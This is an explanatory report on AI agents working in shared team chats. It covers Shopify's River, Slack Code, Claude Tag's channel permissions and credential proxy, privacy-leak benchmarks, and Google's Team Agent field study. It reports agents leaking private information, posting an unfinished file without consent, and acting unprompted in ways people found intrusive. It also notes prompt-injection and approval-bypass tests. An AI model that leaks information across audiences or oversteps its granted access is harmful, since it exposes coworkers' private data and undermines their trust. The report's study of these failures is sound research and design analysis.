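Lütke himself has made the sharpest published criticism of how Shopify's staff use River. In the September interview, he said that employees now toss "slop grenades" at each other, one thing that AI had made worse. Someone tells River or another agent to make a change, approves the result without really reading it, and leaves colleagues to discover that it doesn't look right. Others send long AI-written emails, which the recipients then ask an AI to shorten.

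River had worked in full view for months, and Lütke still singled it out as a tool that makes careless changes easy. His criticism casts some doubt on what Slack's executives argued when they launched Slack Code. Nuñez reported them as saying that visibility protects a company against poor AI output, because colleagues can see the work and step in.

One likely reason is that public channels let people watch but don't ensure that anyone does. The later count works out at about 2,000 sessions a day across more than 5,000 channels. The chief executive's channel attracts over 100 spectators, but a typical thread about a log query probably attracts very few. If nobody looks, the reviewer is still the first person to read the change closely.

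The problem extends beyond Shopify. Osmonbekov cites a 2026 survey of 962 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Of these, 38% said they had received "workslop", meaning AI output that looks polished but needs repair, and they estimated fixing it took 3.4 hours a month. Over half admitted to sending some. About a third of the recipients said they wanted to avoid working with the sender again, which is a problem for a team that depends on people joining each other's threads. The survey relies on people's own estimates, and it doesn't compare open with private use of AI, so it can't show whether public channels reduce the problem.

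Lütke's answer to slop is responsibility, which he says a machine can't take. So Shopify holds employees responsible for their work, including what agents produce for them. The public thread makes that responsibility easier to trace because it shows who asked for a change and who approved it.

The published accounts of River come mainly from Lütke and the engineers who built it, and they don't include the views of employees who dislike the rule. Shopify may also be an unusually easy place to introduce the rule. Its engineers typically spend eight to 16 hours a week programming in pairs, according to Thawar, so many were used to colleagues watching them work long before the company introduced River.

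### Slack's softer rule

Since its early days, Slack has recommended keeping channels public unless someone has a specific reason to restrict them. Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's product chief, told Anthropic that agents reporting on a team's work miss whatever happens in private channels. She accepts that limitation for sensitive material. Otherwise, she thinks, people move to direct messages mainly because they are uncomfortable letting others see their rough drafts and half-formed questions. This discomfort can turn into a sense of surveillance because managers can read the same threads.

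DeLanghe wants colleagues to respond to unfinished work in good faith, so that people feel safe showing it. Shopify removes the private option, but only for River. Shopify's engineers also run other agents on their own machines, sometimes dozens of sessions at once, according to Lütke. An employee who is embarrassed by a basic question can ask one of those agents instead. River's public record may therefore contain few of the questions beginners most want answered. Lütke himself has a private AI "chief of staff", which puts his hardest decisions to several models and sends him their combined advice.

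People at Salesforce, Slack's owner, also learn from each other in a less exposed way. A company-wide channel called How I Slackbot has thousands of members, by DeLanghe's count, who post tips and methods for using Slack's own agent. A product manager at Slack wrote down how he had set up Claude, and other product managers copied his steps. People choose what to show in these posts and can tidy it first, so readers get a clear method but miss the false starts they would see in one of River's threads.

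DeLanghe says old conversations have been a poor store of knowledge. Early research at Slack found that most of what people wrote went unused while colleagues asked the same questions again. Agents might change this because they can read far more than people can. To summarise a project, Slack's agent looks for related keywords, searches the relevant channels, narrows down the results and writes the summary. But in *Slack Wants to Be the Context Harness for Code* (Bronsdon, 2026), DeLanghe admits that Slack isn't always good at determining what is correct. Its search relies on how recent a message is and how much response it drew. A wrong answer that started a lively argument could rank above a correct one that nobody replied to, and a correct answer can go out of date.

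DeLanghe sees no clean way to prove the business value of AI and treats usage figures only as a sign that people have adopted a tool. People who send more messages may be getting more done, or they may be failing to find what they need. For the same reason, an outsider can't tell from River's 59,918 sessions how much the work was worth. Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Nuñez that his company merged ten times as many pull requests as a few months earlier, with about 40% more staff, but that figure doesn't measure the value of the extra work either.

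### Slack Code and approval in the channel

Slack's own engineers found that an agent editing code for an hour in a public channel fills a thread with updates that everyone else has to scroll past. If developers moved to private windows instead, their colleagues could no longer see the work. *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026), the company's launch post, presents the code channel, a separate public space for each task, as the solution.

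DeLanghe said on the podcast Chain of Thought that the agent leaves an entry point in the original conversation, so anyone there can join the channel and get access to a development environment. This matters to people like DeLanghe, who isn't a developer and needed about two months to set up her own. She said that, depending on how the company installed it, the agent may be able to read every public channel as well as the conversation that led to the task.

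When several people steer one agent, they can give it conflicting instructions. DeLanghe says that how well this goes depends on the team's culture, and that Slack's product managers, designers and engineers were already used to working closely together. The software lets everyone redirect the agent equally, so a team without such habits would have to agree on whose instructions count.

Some of Slack's launch partners at first saw no need for the new code channels, because their staff already had agents writing code in ordinary ones. DeLanghe thinks these companies underestimate how far ahead of most customers they are. Steigman and Bowman report that over 70% of code channels open and close within a day. They don't say how long similar tasks took before, and people may mostly use the channels for small tasks. One Slack engineer now immediately deals with minor bugs that used to be filed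 and forgotten.

In Salesforce's example of how approval works, a product manager sees a bug report and asks an agent for a fix. She then brings an engineer into the channel, and the engineer checks the code, runs the preview and tells the agent to go ahead. Slack's statements differ on whether approval is required. The launch post says that high-stakes changes "can" go to a person for approval, but a spokesperson quoted in TNW's *Slack launches Slack Code, where teams and AI agents build together* said the product requires a person's approval before code goes live.

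The approval happens in front of everyone who wants the fix. TNW warns that "a thumbs up in a busy channel is not a code review." Suppose Karl, the product manager at the shop with the faulty checkout page, starts a fix in a code channel. Ruth and Joel look at the preview and each add a thumbs up. Ines, who has to approve the change, may assume at least one of them has read the code. But the preview shows only what the page looks like, and a checkout page can look normal even if it charges customers twice.

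## Claude Tag: permissions that belong to the channel

Karl can start a fix to the payment code even though he can't open that code himself, because the agent can open it for him. Whether the agent should do so depends on whose permissions it uses. A private assistant uses the permissions of its one user, but in Claude Tag, Anthropic attaches permissions to the channel where people call the agent.

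### Why an agent can't borrow a user's access

The first of Anthropic's two reasons is that several people steer the same task. If Ruth starts the investigation and the agent keeps her permissions throughout, Joel and Karl can instruct an agent that can open her email. If the agent instead switches to the permissions of whoever spoke last, it may read the payment code for Ruth and lose access as soon as Karl replies.

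The second reason is that agents now schedule tasks for themselves and react to events long after the person who asked has logged off. If an agent used Ruth's permissions to check for double charges every night, it would have to keep her credentials. The payment database would record Ruth running queries at 3 a.m., and the check would stop working when she left the company. Anthropic expects more work of this kind because it estimates that the length of task an agent can reliably complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

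### Accounts, credentials and memory

Under agent identity, Claude has its own account in every system it uses. Its Slack messages and GitHub pull requests appear under its name, and it queries company data through a service account, which an administrator creates for software to use. Revoking the identity ends Claude's access everywhere at once.

An administrator first sets the tools, code repositories, skills and standing instructions that Claude has by default in every channel of the Slack workspace. The administrator can then override these defaults for individual channels. For example, they might give Claude access to the payment code in the debugging channel, or let it read the company's database from a general channel but change it only from the data team's private one.

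Claude never holds the keys to these accounts. As Anthropic's security documentation describes, each thread gets its own sandbox, which contains no credentials. When Claude needs the database, its request passes through a checkpoint called Agent Proxy at the edge of the sandbox's network. If the request matches a rule for that database, the proxy attaches the credential and sends it on. If the destination is merely on a list of allowed sites, the request goes out without a credential. The proxy blocks everything else. (GitHub requests pass through a separate proxy, according to Anthropic.)

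Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* reports an outside test of this design. Credentials stayed out of the sandbox, the proxy blocked unlisted sites, and Claude refused to follow any of the instructions planted in the messages and files it read. But the proxy can't control what Claude posts in the channel, so colleagues might learn something there that they shouldn't.

Memory follows similar boundaries. Each private channel has its own identity, while public channels share one. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude reads channel notes only in the channel they belong to, and workspace notes everywhere. It can add to the workspace notes from any public channel, but what it learns in a private channel stays there. Claude can therefore use the company's general conventions in a private legal channel without carrying anything it learns there into other channels.

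The boundary is weaker if a private channel becomes public. In July, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, new sessions in such a channel did not read the notes from its private period. Now the notes stay with the channel and Claude continues to use them. Since anyone in a channel can ask Claude what it remembers, a team should read the notes before making the channel public.

### One request under three rules

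Suppose the administrator has given the debugging channel read access to the payment code. Ruth, Joel and Ines can open the code themselves, but Karl can't. He asks Claude to read it and explain the double charges.

Let *C* be everything the channel's permissions cover, and *Uᵢ* everything that person *i* can open with their own accounts. When person *i* asks about a resource *r*, the agent may read it under each rule only if:

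- **Channel's permissions:** *r* ∈ *C*
- **Requester's permissions:** *r* ∈ *Uᵢ*
- **Both:** *r* ∈ *C* ∩ *Uᵢ*

The table adds three more requests. Ruth's private notes are a file that only she can open and that the channel's permissions don't cover.

| Request | Channel's permissions | Requester's permissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl asks about the payment code | Claude explains code Karl can't open | Refused | Refused |
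| Ruth asks about the payment code | Answered, and Karl can read the answer | Answered, and Karl can read the answer | Answered, and Karl can read the answer |
| Ruth asks about her private notes | Refused | Answered in front of the whole channel | Refused |
| A check runs every night | Works | Needs someone's stored credentials | Needs a stand-in for the missing requester |

With the channel's permissions, Karl can get a quick answer without interrupting an engineer. He can also read the code piece by piece through Claude, and if the channel had write access, he could have Claude draft changes to it. Ruth's notes are safe because Claude doesn't use anyone's personal credentials.

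Slack's developer guide, *Agent design*, recommends that an agent work with the requester's permissions, so it shouldn't use anything that person couldn't open. The security company Tenable points out that Slack's GitHub integration works this way, using each person's access token. This rule stops Karl, but it lets Ruth accidentally bring her private notes into a shared thread. Slack therefore also asks developers to make agents aware of their audience and to keep private information in direct messages, private channels or messages that only one person can see.

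Requiring both permissions prevents Karl's request and Ruth's accident, but it also means refusing more requests. Karl can still read the answer when Ruth asks about the code, because none of the three rules depends on who else will read it. *Multiplayer Tool Calling*, from the documentation of Mattermost, another chat platform, treats what everyone else in the channel sees as a separate question from who may approve an agent's use of a tool and whose credentials the tool runs on.

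To also protect information from readers, the agent would have to use only what all *n* members of the channel can open, or *C* ∩ *U*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Uₙ*. Even that wouldn't prevent every unwelcome disclosure, because being allowed to open something doesn't mean being allowed to share it. In one case from Google's field study of team agents, an unfinished poster was shared without permission.

### How often agents leak information

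A company could instead let the agent see everything and tell it to keep certain things from certain people. The available measurements suggest this is unreliable.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the problem to the single-user training that Yang and colleagues described. When several people's information sits in the same context window, the text a model can take into account at once, the model has no dependable record of what belongs to whom. The report cites tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarizing meetings with several participants leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even with explicit privacy instructions. It adds that leading models fail tests of multi-user access control and do worse as conversations get longer, which matters in a busy channel, where threads can get very long.

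El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, looked for leaks inside the system as well as in its answers. They wrote 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work, tested five models, and collected 4,979 valid runs. They compared single agents with groups of agents that divided up the work:

| Where they looked | Setting | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Single agent | 43.2% |
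| Final answers | Several agents | 27.2% |
| Final answers, messages between agents and shared memory | Several agents | 68.9% |

A company that inspected only the final answers would therefore think that using several agents had improved privacy, and would miss most of the exposure. Private data in an agent's memory may not have reached a person, but in Claude Tag everyone in a channel can read the channel's notes. The exact rates are a poor guide to current products because the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. The experiment also used groups of agents rather than one agent serving a group of people.

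Giving each person a private agent would keep personal files apart, but the agents would still have to exchange information to do shared work. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement. Each person has an agent with its own files, tools and rules, and the agents must cooperate on tasks such as booking travel or changing software. Each of the 124 tasks has five versions: one without an attacker, and four in which someone tries to disrupt the collaboration, compromise tools or evidence, extract private information, or get around an approval.

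Wang and colleagues count a privacy harm when protected information reaches someone who isn't authorised to have it in that situation, even if others are allowed to know it. They score this separately from task success, because a buyer's agent can close a deal and still reveal the buyer's maximum price. Cooperation between the separate agents was still difficult. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 34% of runs on software tasks split among four owners, including runs with an attacker, and in 83% on travel tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't test a shared agent on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from keeping the agents separate.

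These results support Anthropic's decision to use credentials to enforce the boundaries between channels. An agent in the marketing channel can't reveal a legal document it has no access to, even if it misjudges its audience. Within a channel, this protection depends on what the administrator chooses to connect.

### Anthropic's remedies, and the checks it has planned

Anthropic acknowledges that people can use Claude to access things they can't open themselves. In its June article, the company calls this "unusual" but considers it a necessary step for autonomous agents that serve whole teams.

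Its main remedy is to limit each channel's permissions to what the least-privileged member may see. In the debugging channel, that would mean removing the agent's access to the payment code because Karl doesn't have it, which would make the agent useless for the job. The team could instead give Karl access to the code, move the work to a channel without him, or decide that it doesn't mind him reading Claude's explanations. Often there is no single least-privileged member. If Karl can open the customer list but not the code, and Ines can open the code but not the list, a channel with both of them should have access to neither. In a public channel, the administrator also has to consider every employee who might join later.

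The other remedy is to restrict who may call Claude. Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* says that by default anyone in the connected Slack workspace can call it, even without a Claude account. Enterprise customers can limit this by role, but Team customers can only limit it to members of their Claude organisation. According to the July documentation, neither plan lets customers set a list of permitted callers for one channel. Claude ignores replies from people who aren't allowed to call it, but they can still read its answers to everyone else. Claude is off by default in channels with guests, and it never works in channels shared with another company.

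In June, Anthropic announced two further checks. One would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The other would allow an action only if both the channel and the requester have permission for it, so Claude would refuse Karl's request.

Neither check seems to have shipped by early December 2026. Anthropic's documentation still says that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked", and the *Release notes* (2026), which run to November 12, mention neither.

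Anthropic has instead added a way to use personal accounts in channels. *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on a personal website, dates the announcement to September 24 and repeats its example, in which Priya asks Claude to compare the plan in her Google Drive with what her team has released. Claude uses the channel's access to read the code changes and Priya's access to read the plan, then posts the comparison in the channel.

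When Priya makes a request, Claude can now use anything that either she or the channel can open (*C* ∪ *Uᵢ*). The planned check would have limited Claude to what both can open. The new feature makes Claude more useful to Priya but doesn't solve the problem with Karl and the payment code. It also brings back the risk, which agent identity had removed, that Claude could show someone's private documents to the whole channel.

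Anthropic has added several safeguards to this feature. Claude asks Priya for permission in a prompt that only she can see, and she can choose to review every result before it appears. Neither her colleagues nor scheduled tasks can use her accounts. If she chooses automatic posting, Claude first checks the result for sensitive content such as salaries, medical details or unannounced plans. Anthropic describes this check as "a screen, not a guarantee", and the check doesn't take into account whether the other people in the channel have the same access as Priya. Enterprise administrators can require a review of every result, but no administrator can switch the feature off for a whole organisation.

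### Finding out who asked

At launch, Anthropic promised a log showing who requested each task, but it now states in its documentation that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked." Pull requests link back to the Slack thread they came from, and scheduled tasks show who created them. Other actions can be harder to trace. If Karl has Claude look up a customer's payments, the payment system records a query by Claude's service account, and an investigator then has to find the thread that led to it.

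Enterprise customers can read full transcripts of Claude's sessions through a separate interface. Anthropic also offers an export of network requests but warns that some may be missing, so Claude may have made a request that the export doesn't list. An account owner can have inactive sessions and their transcripts deleted after 30 days or more, and Anthropic says these deletions are not recorded in the organisation's audit log.

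Borah (2026) argues in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, that agent identity gives every action "a clean, revocable owner" but leaves open who had the authority to request the action. A complete log of requesters would help a company investigate that afterwards, but it wouldn't stop Karl from asking.

### How much access to give at first

Anthropic's advice on how much access Claude should start with is inconsistent. The June article says the teams that get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start and cut back later, but the same paragraph advises administrators to start with a baseline in a few channels, read the audit trail, and extend access "one deliberate grant at a time".

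Besides Anthropic's general preference for open information, one reason to give Claude broad access is that connections are more useful in combination. To find out which customers paid twice, for example, Claude needs the code, the error logs and the order records. An administrator who connects only the error logs as a trial may conclude that Claude isn't much help.

One reason to grant access cautiously is that too little access is easier to notice and fix than too much. When Claude can't reach a site, it names the site in the thread so that an administrator can add it. Excess access can go unnoticed until someone reads a document they shouldn't have seen, and revoking the connection doesn't undo that. Claude's incomplete logs also make it harder to tell from the audit trail whether a grant was a mistake.

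A sensible compromise is to give Claude broad access to information that everyone in the channel may already see, and to add anything else piece by piece. A diagram in Anthropic's article shows a similar approach, with broad, low-risk tools in shared channels and personal or team-specific ones in direct messages. For the debugging channel, the administrator could connect the error logs and product documentation on the first day but hold back customers' addresses.

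Slack tells developers to start with restrictive defaults and expand them as the agent earns trust. That works for actions such as releasing a fix, where the main worry is that the agent will make a mistake, but less well for access to information. A year of accurate answers from Claude doesn't settle whether Karl should be reading the payment code.

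## Google's Team Agent: a field study in more than 20 teams

An agent with permission to open a file can still show it to the wrong person or bring it up at a bad moment. Google learned a lot about such mistakes when it put Team Agent, a proactive agent, into the group chats and documents of more than 20 of its own teams. Over five months, the deployment produced more than 41,000 conversational turns. In June and July 2026, Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams about working with the agent.

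### An agent that doesn't wait to be asked

Team Agent has its own account, as Claude does in Claude Tag, and a memory that belongs to the team. People can ask it questions, but it also comments on documents, tags people in bug reports, suggests meetings and reacts to messages with emojis, all without being asked. It coaches people too, for example by sending someone a private message about the tone of a remark in the team chat. It is friendly by default, with jokes and praise.

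Teams opted in to the agent and could list the members the agent was allowed to message privately. People could hide an item from the agent by tagging it. The developers kept one-to-one conversations separate from the group chat, so the agent couldn't repeat to the team what someone had told it in private.

Qadri and colleagues asked each person to describe a time when the agent helped and a time when it had a bad effect on the team. The study therefore contains many incidents and explanations, but it can't show how often such incidents happen. The interviewers chose both enthusiasts and critics, and they relied on people's memories rather than chat logs. Eight of the 17 interviewees had used the agent for a month or less, four of them for only a week.

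Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the paper. The interviewers hadn't helped build the agent, told participants so, and promised that the developers wouldn't see identifying data. The long list of complaints is fairly credible, because a company studying its own product has more reason to play down failures than to exaggerate them. But the agent was unusually forward and sociable, and a team whose agent speaks only when called would avoid some of the complaints.

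### What it found and tidied up

One participant had posted a design document in the team chat, where newer messages buried it. A month later, a technical lead asked Team Agent about design documents, the agent found that one, and the lead approved it. The lead had had access to the document all along but hadn't looked for it. Anthropic and Slack promise that open channels will help agents find this kind of overlooked information.

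Another participant described a bug that the agent found "through a path that I think no human would have possibly tried". When two people were monopolising a channel with 1,500 members, the agent nudged them to continue in a side thread. When a different exchange dragged on, it suggested a meeting. The participant whose design document had resurfaced also appreciated a private message from the agent about work that had drifted from the team's plan.

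The agent sent the nudge, the meeting suggestion and the message about the plan without being asked. Qadri and colleagues conclude that its freedom to act produced both its greatest successes and its most damaging failures. A company that switches off all unprompted behaviour would avoid those failures but also lose the successes.

### Old documents and a vice president

A team's shared folder usually holds both current and abandoned plans. The people who wrote them remember which is which, but Team Agent treated every file as equally current and authoritative. It quoted outdated or speculative notes in discussions, and one participant described it as "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land".

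Once, the agent compared different versions of a team's documents and mistook the changes between them for contradictions. It left comments throughout saying that passages needed updating or didn't match. The next morning, developers found many notifications and spent time on false errors instead of their own work. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody wanted or opened.

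These failures complicate Anthropic's advice to write everything down. An agent can find a decision that is written down, but the record alone doesn't show when the decision has lapsed, and a team that records more will accumulate more outdated text. Labels such as "draft", "current" and "replaced" would help, but someone has to keep them up to date, and an agent may trust an old plan even more if it is still labeled "current".

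Team Agent also had trouble telling who does what. It tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs. A roster might have prevented this if it had named the engineer who looks at new bugs first. If it had listed only the vice president's responsibility for the product, the agent could have taken that as a reason to tag them.

### Nine people and one intern

The agent's position in the team was just as unclear. One participant compared it to "an intern, but there's nine people on the team telling them" what to do.

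Yang and colleagues test a version of this problem by giving a model requests from several users at once and scoring which ones it accepts. The model should defer to whoever has more authority and put the overall objective first, for example by preferring company interests and security requirements to someone's personal side request. These priorities would help an agent that gets conflicting requests from a vice president and a new engineer, but they don't help much when nine colleagues of equal rank disagree about how often the agent should speak.

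Even the effect of a single instruction can be hard to trace. One participant told the agent to stop responding so much. It answered "Sure", but the participant had no idea where its memory had changed. When a team shares an agent, the other members would also want to know about the change. Otherwise, a colleague who liked the frequent replies might think the agent was broken and tell it to reply more often again.

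People also disagreed about whether the agent should have any authority over them. Some disliked taking direction from it, and one participant said colleagues didn't want to be "babysat". Others wanted an agent that would contradict them, as a good programme manager does. One person thought feedback on someone's behaviour should only come from a manager. But a participant who was a manager thought an agent could be useful for speaking up about a manager's bad conduct when no one else dared to.

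In one team, the engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to "stop talking". The agent messaged the lead privately, asking them as a fellow team member to give such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. Another participant was unsettled to hear that the agent had privately objected to the language and mood of a sarcastic joke. One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns. A member of another team insisted that teammates are human and Team Agent isn't.

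A team can decide whose instructions an agent follows and whom it may correct without first settling what the agent is. One participant proposed a code of conduct for agents, with company-wide rules that each team could add to. Qadri and colleagues support this idea and also want companies to state where an agent stands in the hierarchy, so that it is clear who is responsible for its actions.

Several people connected the question of authority with their own future. One insisted that humans should set the direction because "we're paid to make those decisions". The manager worried about learning, since people need real responsibilities to improve at their jobs and advance. This argument for leaving some decisions to people differs from the two discussed in connection with Anthropic, which were judgement and accountability. It would still apply if an agent made the decision equally well and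 a human took responsibility for it.

### The unfinished poster

One participant was working on a poster and kept the file in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the file. The participant recalled thinking, "No, no, no. It's not ready."

The whole team could already open the file, so no permission rule would have stopped this. A human colleague would probably have understood from "can't wait to show you" that the file hadn't been shown yet. The hiding tag would have worked only if the participant had thought to use it before the conversation started.

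Participants also worried about the agent carrying information between chats. Some teams used one instance of the agent, with a single memory, in several chats at once, and one participant didn't want what it learned in a space of 20 people to reach a space of 1,500. Another participant discussed sensitive or early ideas in a channel reserved for team leads, and wanted an agent that had access to those discussions and could judge when to avoid revealing them elsewhere.

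Google's strict separation between private and group conversations prevented some leaks but made the agent less useful. A participant compared it with a human programme manager, who can act on what people say in confidence without repeating it. If Ines tells the manager privately that she may be on leave in March, the manager can plan the payment work around her absence without telling the team why. Team Agent couldn't do this because the software blocked it from using any private context in the group. An agent with better judgement might be able to work under looser rules, but one participant observed that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell what to share broadly and what to keep within the team.

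### Interruptions and false signals

Team Agent sometimes interrupted a lively debate to offer mediation. One participant recalled that colleagues were adding different points of view to a discussion, and doing fine in the chat, when the agent said that one person seemed to be talking about A and another about B and asked whether they would like to meet. Another participant explained that such an offer is more annoying than an ordinary irrelevant message because somebody then has to turn down a meeting that neither colleague wanted.

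*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes similar trouble with Koala, an agent for group brainstorming in Slack. People preferred working with it but felt overwhelmed by its unprompted contributions.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, measured how well models choose when to post a message in a group conversation. Groups of two to four people held a typed conversation about research or a trip they were planning. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that an agent could usefully have posted, and marked the ideal point for each message and the stretch of conversation in which it would have been acceptable. The researchers then gave the messages to 15 models, which had to decide when to post them. They also tested people who had not taken part in the conversations.

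| Who chose the moment | What they could see | Matched someone's ideal point | Fell in someone's acceptable stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The conversation so far | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models | The same, plus the next five messages | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models | The whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outsiders | The conversation so far | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | Nothing | 3.7% | 25.5% |

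An agent in a live chat faces the conditions in the first row. There, models posted 46.4% of messages before anyone would have found them acceptable, and only 1% too late. About 93% of the reasons the models gave for speaking were only that the message was relevant, and almost none were about whether to wait. A short delay wouldn't solve the problem, since seeing five more messages barely improved the result. The outsiders didn't do much better than the models, so part of the difficulty is the task itself.

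Better timing would not have fixed the mediation incident, because the debaters at Google didn't want a mediator at any point. An agent also has to recognise when it has nothing to add. The experiment hardly tests this, because participants had written the messages to be useful and so rejected a message outright in only 44 of 1,091 judgements.

Even a small contribution can mislead people. In many teams, an emoji under a message means that someone has seen it or is dealing with it. Team Agent added emojis in the middle of conversations, and people wasted effort trying to work out what they meant.

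More seriously, a participant who posted a problem in the team chat found that colleagues stayed silent once the agent had responded. "People don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it," the participant said, although the agent wasn't helping at all. The participant called this a "bystander effect". Experiments have since examined a related behaviour, diffusion of responsibility among agents. In a busy channel, an unhelpful reply like this is worse than no reply, because colleagues can see that a question with no replies still needs an answer. An agent could reduce this problem by saying whether it has taken on the task or only has a suggestion, and by leaving the question visibly open in the second case.

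### People who felt watched

Several participants felt the agent was monitoring them. "It feels like big brother," one said. The private messages about tone made this worse, and another participant felt a "need to be super positive all the time", because otherwise the agent would complain. A third had long encouraged candid conversation in the team chat and found that the agent's presence undermined it.

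Some people moved conversations away from the agent. One took discussions about hiring to a channel without it, and another set up a private chat to keep a sense of autonomy. A participant suspected that their team had been using its main chat less since the agent was added.

This is a serious problem for default visibility, which gives an agent context only while people talk in the open. Suppose Ruth and Ines doubt that the shop's payment module is worth saving. They used to say so in the channel, but now they say it privately because the agent once commented on Ruth's tone. The agent reads the channel, finds no objection to the module and proposes building three new features on it. Joel and Karl can't correct the proposal because they didn't hear the doubts either. The channel still looks like a full record of the team's thinking, so nobody has an obvious reason to check for gaps.

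Some retreat is harmless, since hiring discussions name people and probably belong in a restricted channel whether or not an agent is present. Losing ordinary talk about work, such as a half-formed doubt or a blunt opinion of a draft, does more harm. The interviews can't show how much of this talk disappeared. Qadri and colleagues didn't measure the change in chat activity, and they recommend that later studies use conversation logs. Google could count the messages people sent each other before and after the agent joined, and compare the counts with those from the same months in teams that adopted it later.

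Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent gathered and stored data in much the same way as the email and chat systems employees already used. People became uneasy because it took part actively in conversations and presented itself as a peer. A quieter agent with the same access would probably attract fewer complaints while collecting just as much data. A company that treats the discomfort purely as a design fault may end up hiding the monitoring instead of limiting it. The question is also reaching a wider public. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information.

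*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) measured how observation changes the way people work, although the observer was a person rather than an AI agent. Workers in an experiment sorted items into categories with the help of AI recommendations. They relied on the AI 30.5% of the time when a human resources specialist couldn't see whether they did, and about 26% of the time when the specialist could, a drop of 14%. Their answers also became less accurate. They accepted worse results to look less dependent on AI, even though the specialist could see the results too. The experiment didn't test conversation or an agent in a group chat, but it gives some reason to believe the Team Agent participants who said they had changed their behaviour.

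Shopify's executives report the opposite experience with River, whose public threads attract colleagues who want to learn. The difference may arise because a River thread typically starts when somebody asks for help, so that person chooses what to make public, whereas Team Agent also commented on conversations between people.

### Whose consent counts

Despite Google's opt-in rule, not everyone felt they had agreed to the agent. One participant said it had been "thrust upon us". Another complained that nobody on the team had accepted private messages from it, although the agent could send them only under the team's own list. The participant may not have known about the list, since a team administrator can set one up correctly without telling the people on it.

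People who felt they had a say were more forgiving. One team had been experimenting with AI for some time to improve how it wrote complicated reports, and its members saw Team Agent as the next experiment. A participant there compared it to a puppy that was fun and full of potential but couldn't be trusted yet. Someone in another team put the agent's faults down to a "learning curve". But the person who felt it had been forced on the team regarded nearly all its unprompted comments as an intrusion.

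Qadri and colleagues conclude that teams should decide for themselves whether to adopt an agent, rather than have their company impose one. The interviews are consistent with this, but the cause could also run the other way, because people who come to like an agent may remember adopting it as their own choice. The advice also doesn't settle what happens to people who didn't agree. If three team members vote for the agent and one votes against, it will still read that person's messages, and an engineer who joins six months later will have had no vote. The team could repeat the vote after a month or two and keep at least one channel without the agent. Qadri and colleagues suggest spaces of that kind, which would let people talk without the agent openly instead of arranging it in secret.

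### Autonomy that has to be earned

Participants largely wanted what Anthropic recommends, an agent that starts with little freedom and gains more as it does well. Team Agent started with a lot of freedom. One participant said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Another compared it with a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and harder ones after doing those well. This person thought an agent that goes straight to a difficult task and does it badly will put people off.

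Some teams chose to introduce the agent in stages. One treated it like a new hire and gave it low-stakes work in the team's chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another confined it to what a participant called a "walled garden". Another participant suggested that the agent should prove itself on tasks people give it before starting any of its own, because "if you don't trust it on reactivity, proactivity is very scary".

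The agent's abilities were so uneven that they caused problems. A participant noted that it did some things very well and others very badly, a combination that is rare in one person. It could be great at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong". People reasonably assume that a new colleague who solves a hard bug also knows not to tag a vice president in it, but this assumption was wrong for Team Agent.

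This supports extending autonomy separately for each kind of task, but it also shows that the kinds have to be narrower than a job title or roster entry. "Handling bugs" includes finding a fault, deciding how serious it is, and choosing whom to tell and when. The participant who praised the agent for the obscure bug also complained that the same proactive behaviour had "polluted" documents when the agent misjudged a situation. If the team had recorded only whether the bugs were real, the agent would have earned more freedom even in the part of the work it did badly.

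The two parts also differ in how easily they can be checked. An engineer can reproduce a bug and settle within minutes whether it exists, but no test can establish whether a comment was welcome, and the people it annoyed may stop reading. One participant learned early on not to trust the agent and began to ignore it. Someone who does this won't notice if the agent improves. A drop in complaints can also mislead, because people may have given up on the agent.

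It is hard to say how long a team should persist. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with an AI teammate in short weekly sessions over five weeks. In some teams the agent challenged quick agreement, and in others it invited quieter members to speak. Students consistently rated the inviting agent as less helpful, but the teams that had it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end. Students' ratings of the agents tracked what the agents did in each session, not the students' earlier trust in AI.

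Early judgements of an agent can therefore miss effects on the team that take longer to appear, and a poor start may improve. The study was small, the chats lasted about ten minutes, and the students rated their own teamwork. They also took part as members of a course, whereas Google's engineers could mute the agent or start another chat. Nixon and colleagues give some reason to doubt the harshest judgements from people who had used Team Agent for a week, but a team with a product to ship has less reason to wait for the agent to become useful.

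Starting with tight limits also has a drawback, since the agent found the obscure bug by doing something nobody would have thought to request. A team could preserve more of this useful initiative by restricting what the agent says before restricting what it investigates. In the debugging channel, the agent might search the code and logs freely from the first day but send its findings only to Joel. He would note which were correct and, separately, which were worth passing on and to whom. After a month, the team might let the agent file confirmed bugs itself, while Joel still decided who should hear about them.

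## Microsoft Research: when shared records stop matching the work

Team Agent could quote a team's abandoned plans even when it had access to the current ones. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe a wider form of this problem that affects people as well as agents. They argue that access to the same information doesn't give a team a shared basis for action, because goals, plans and roles remain in the records after their meaning for the work has changed.

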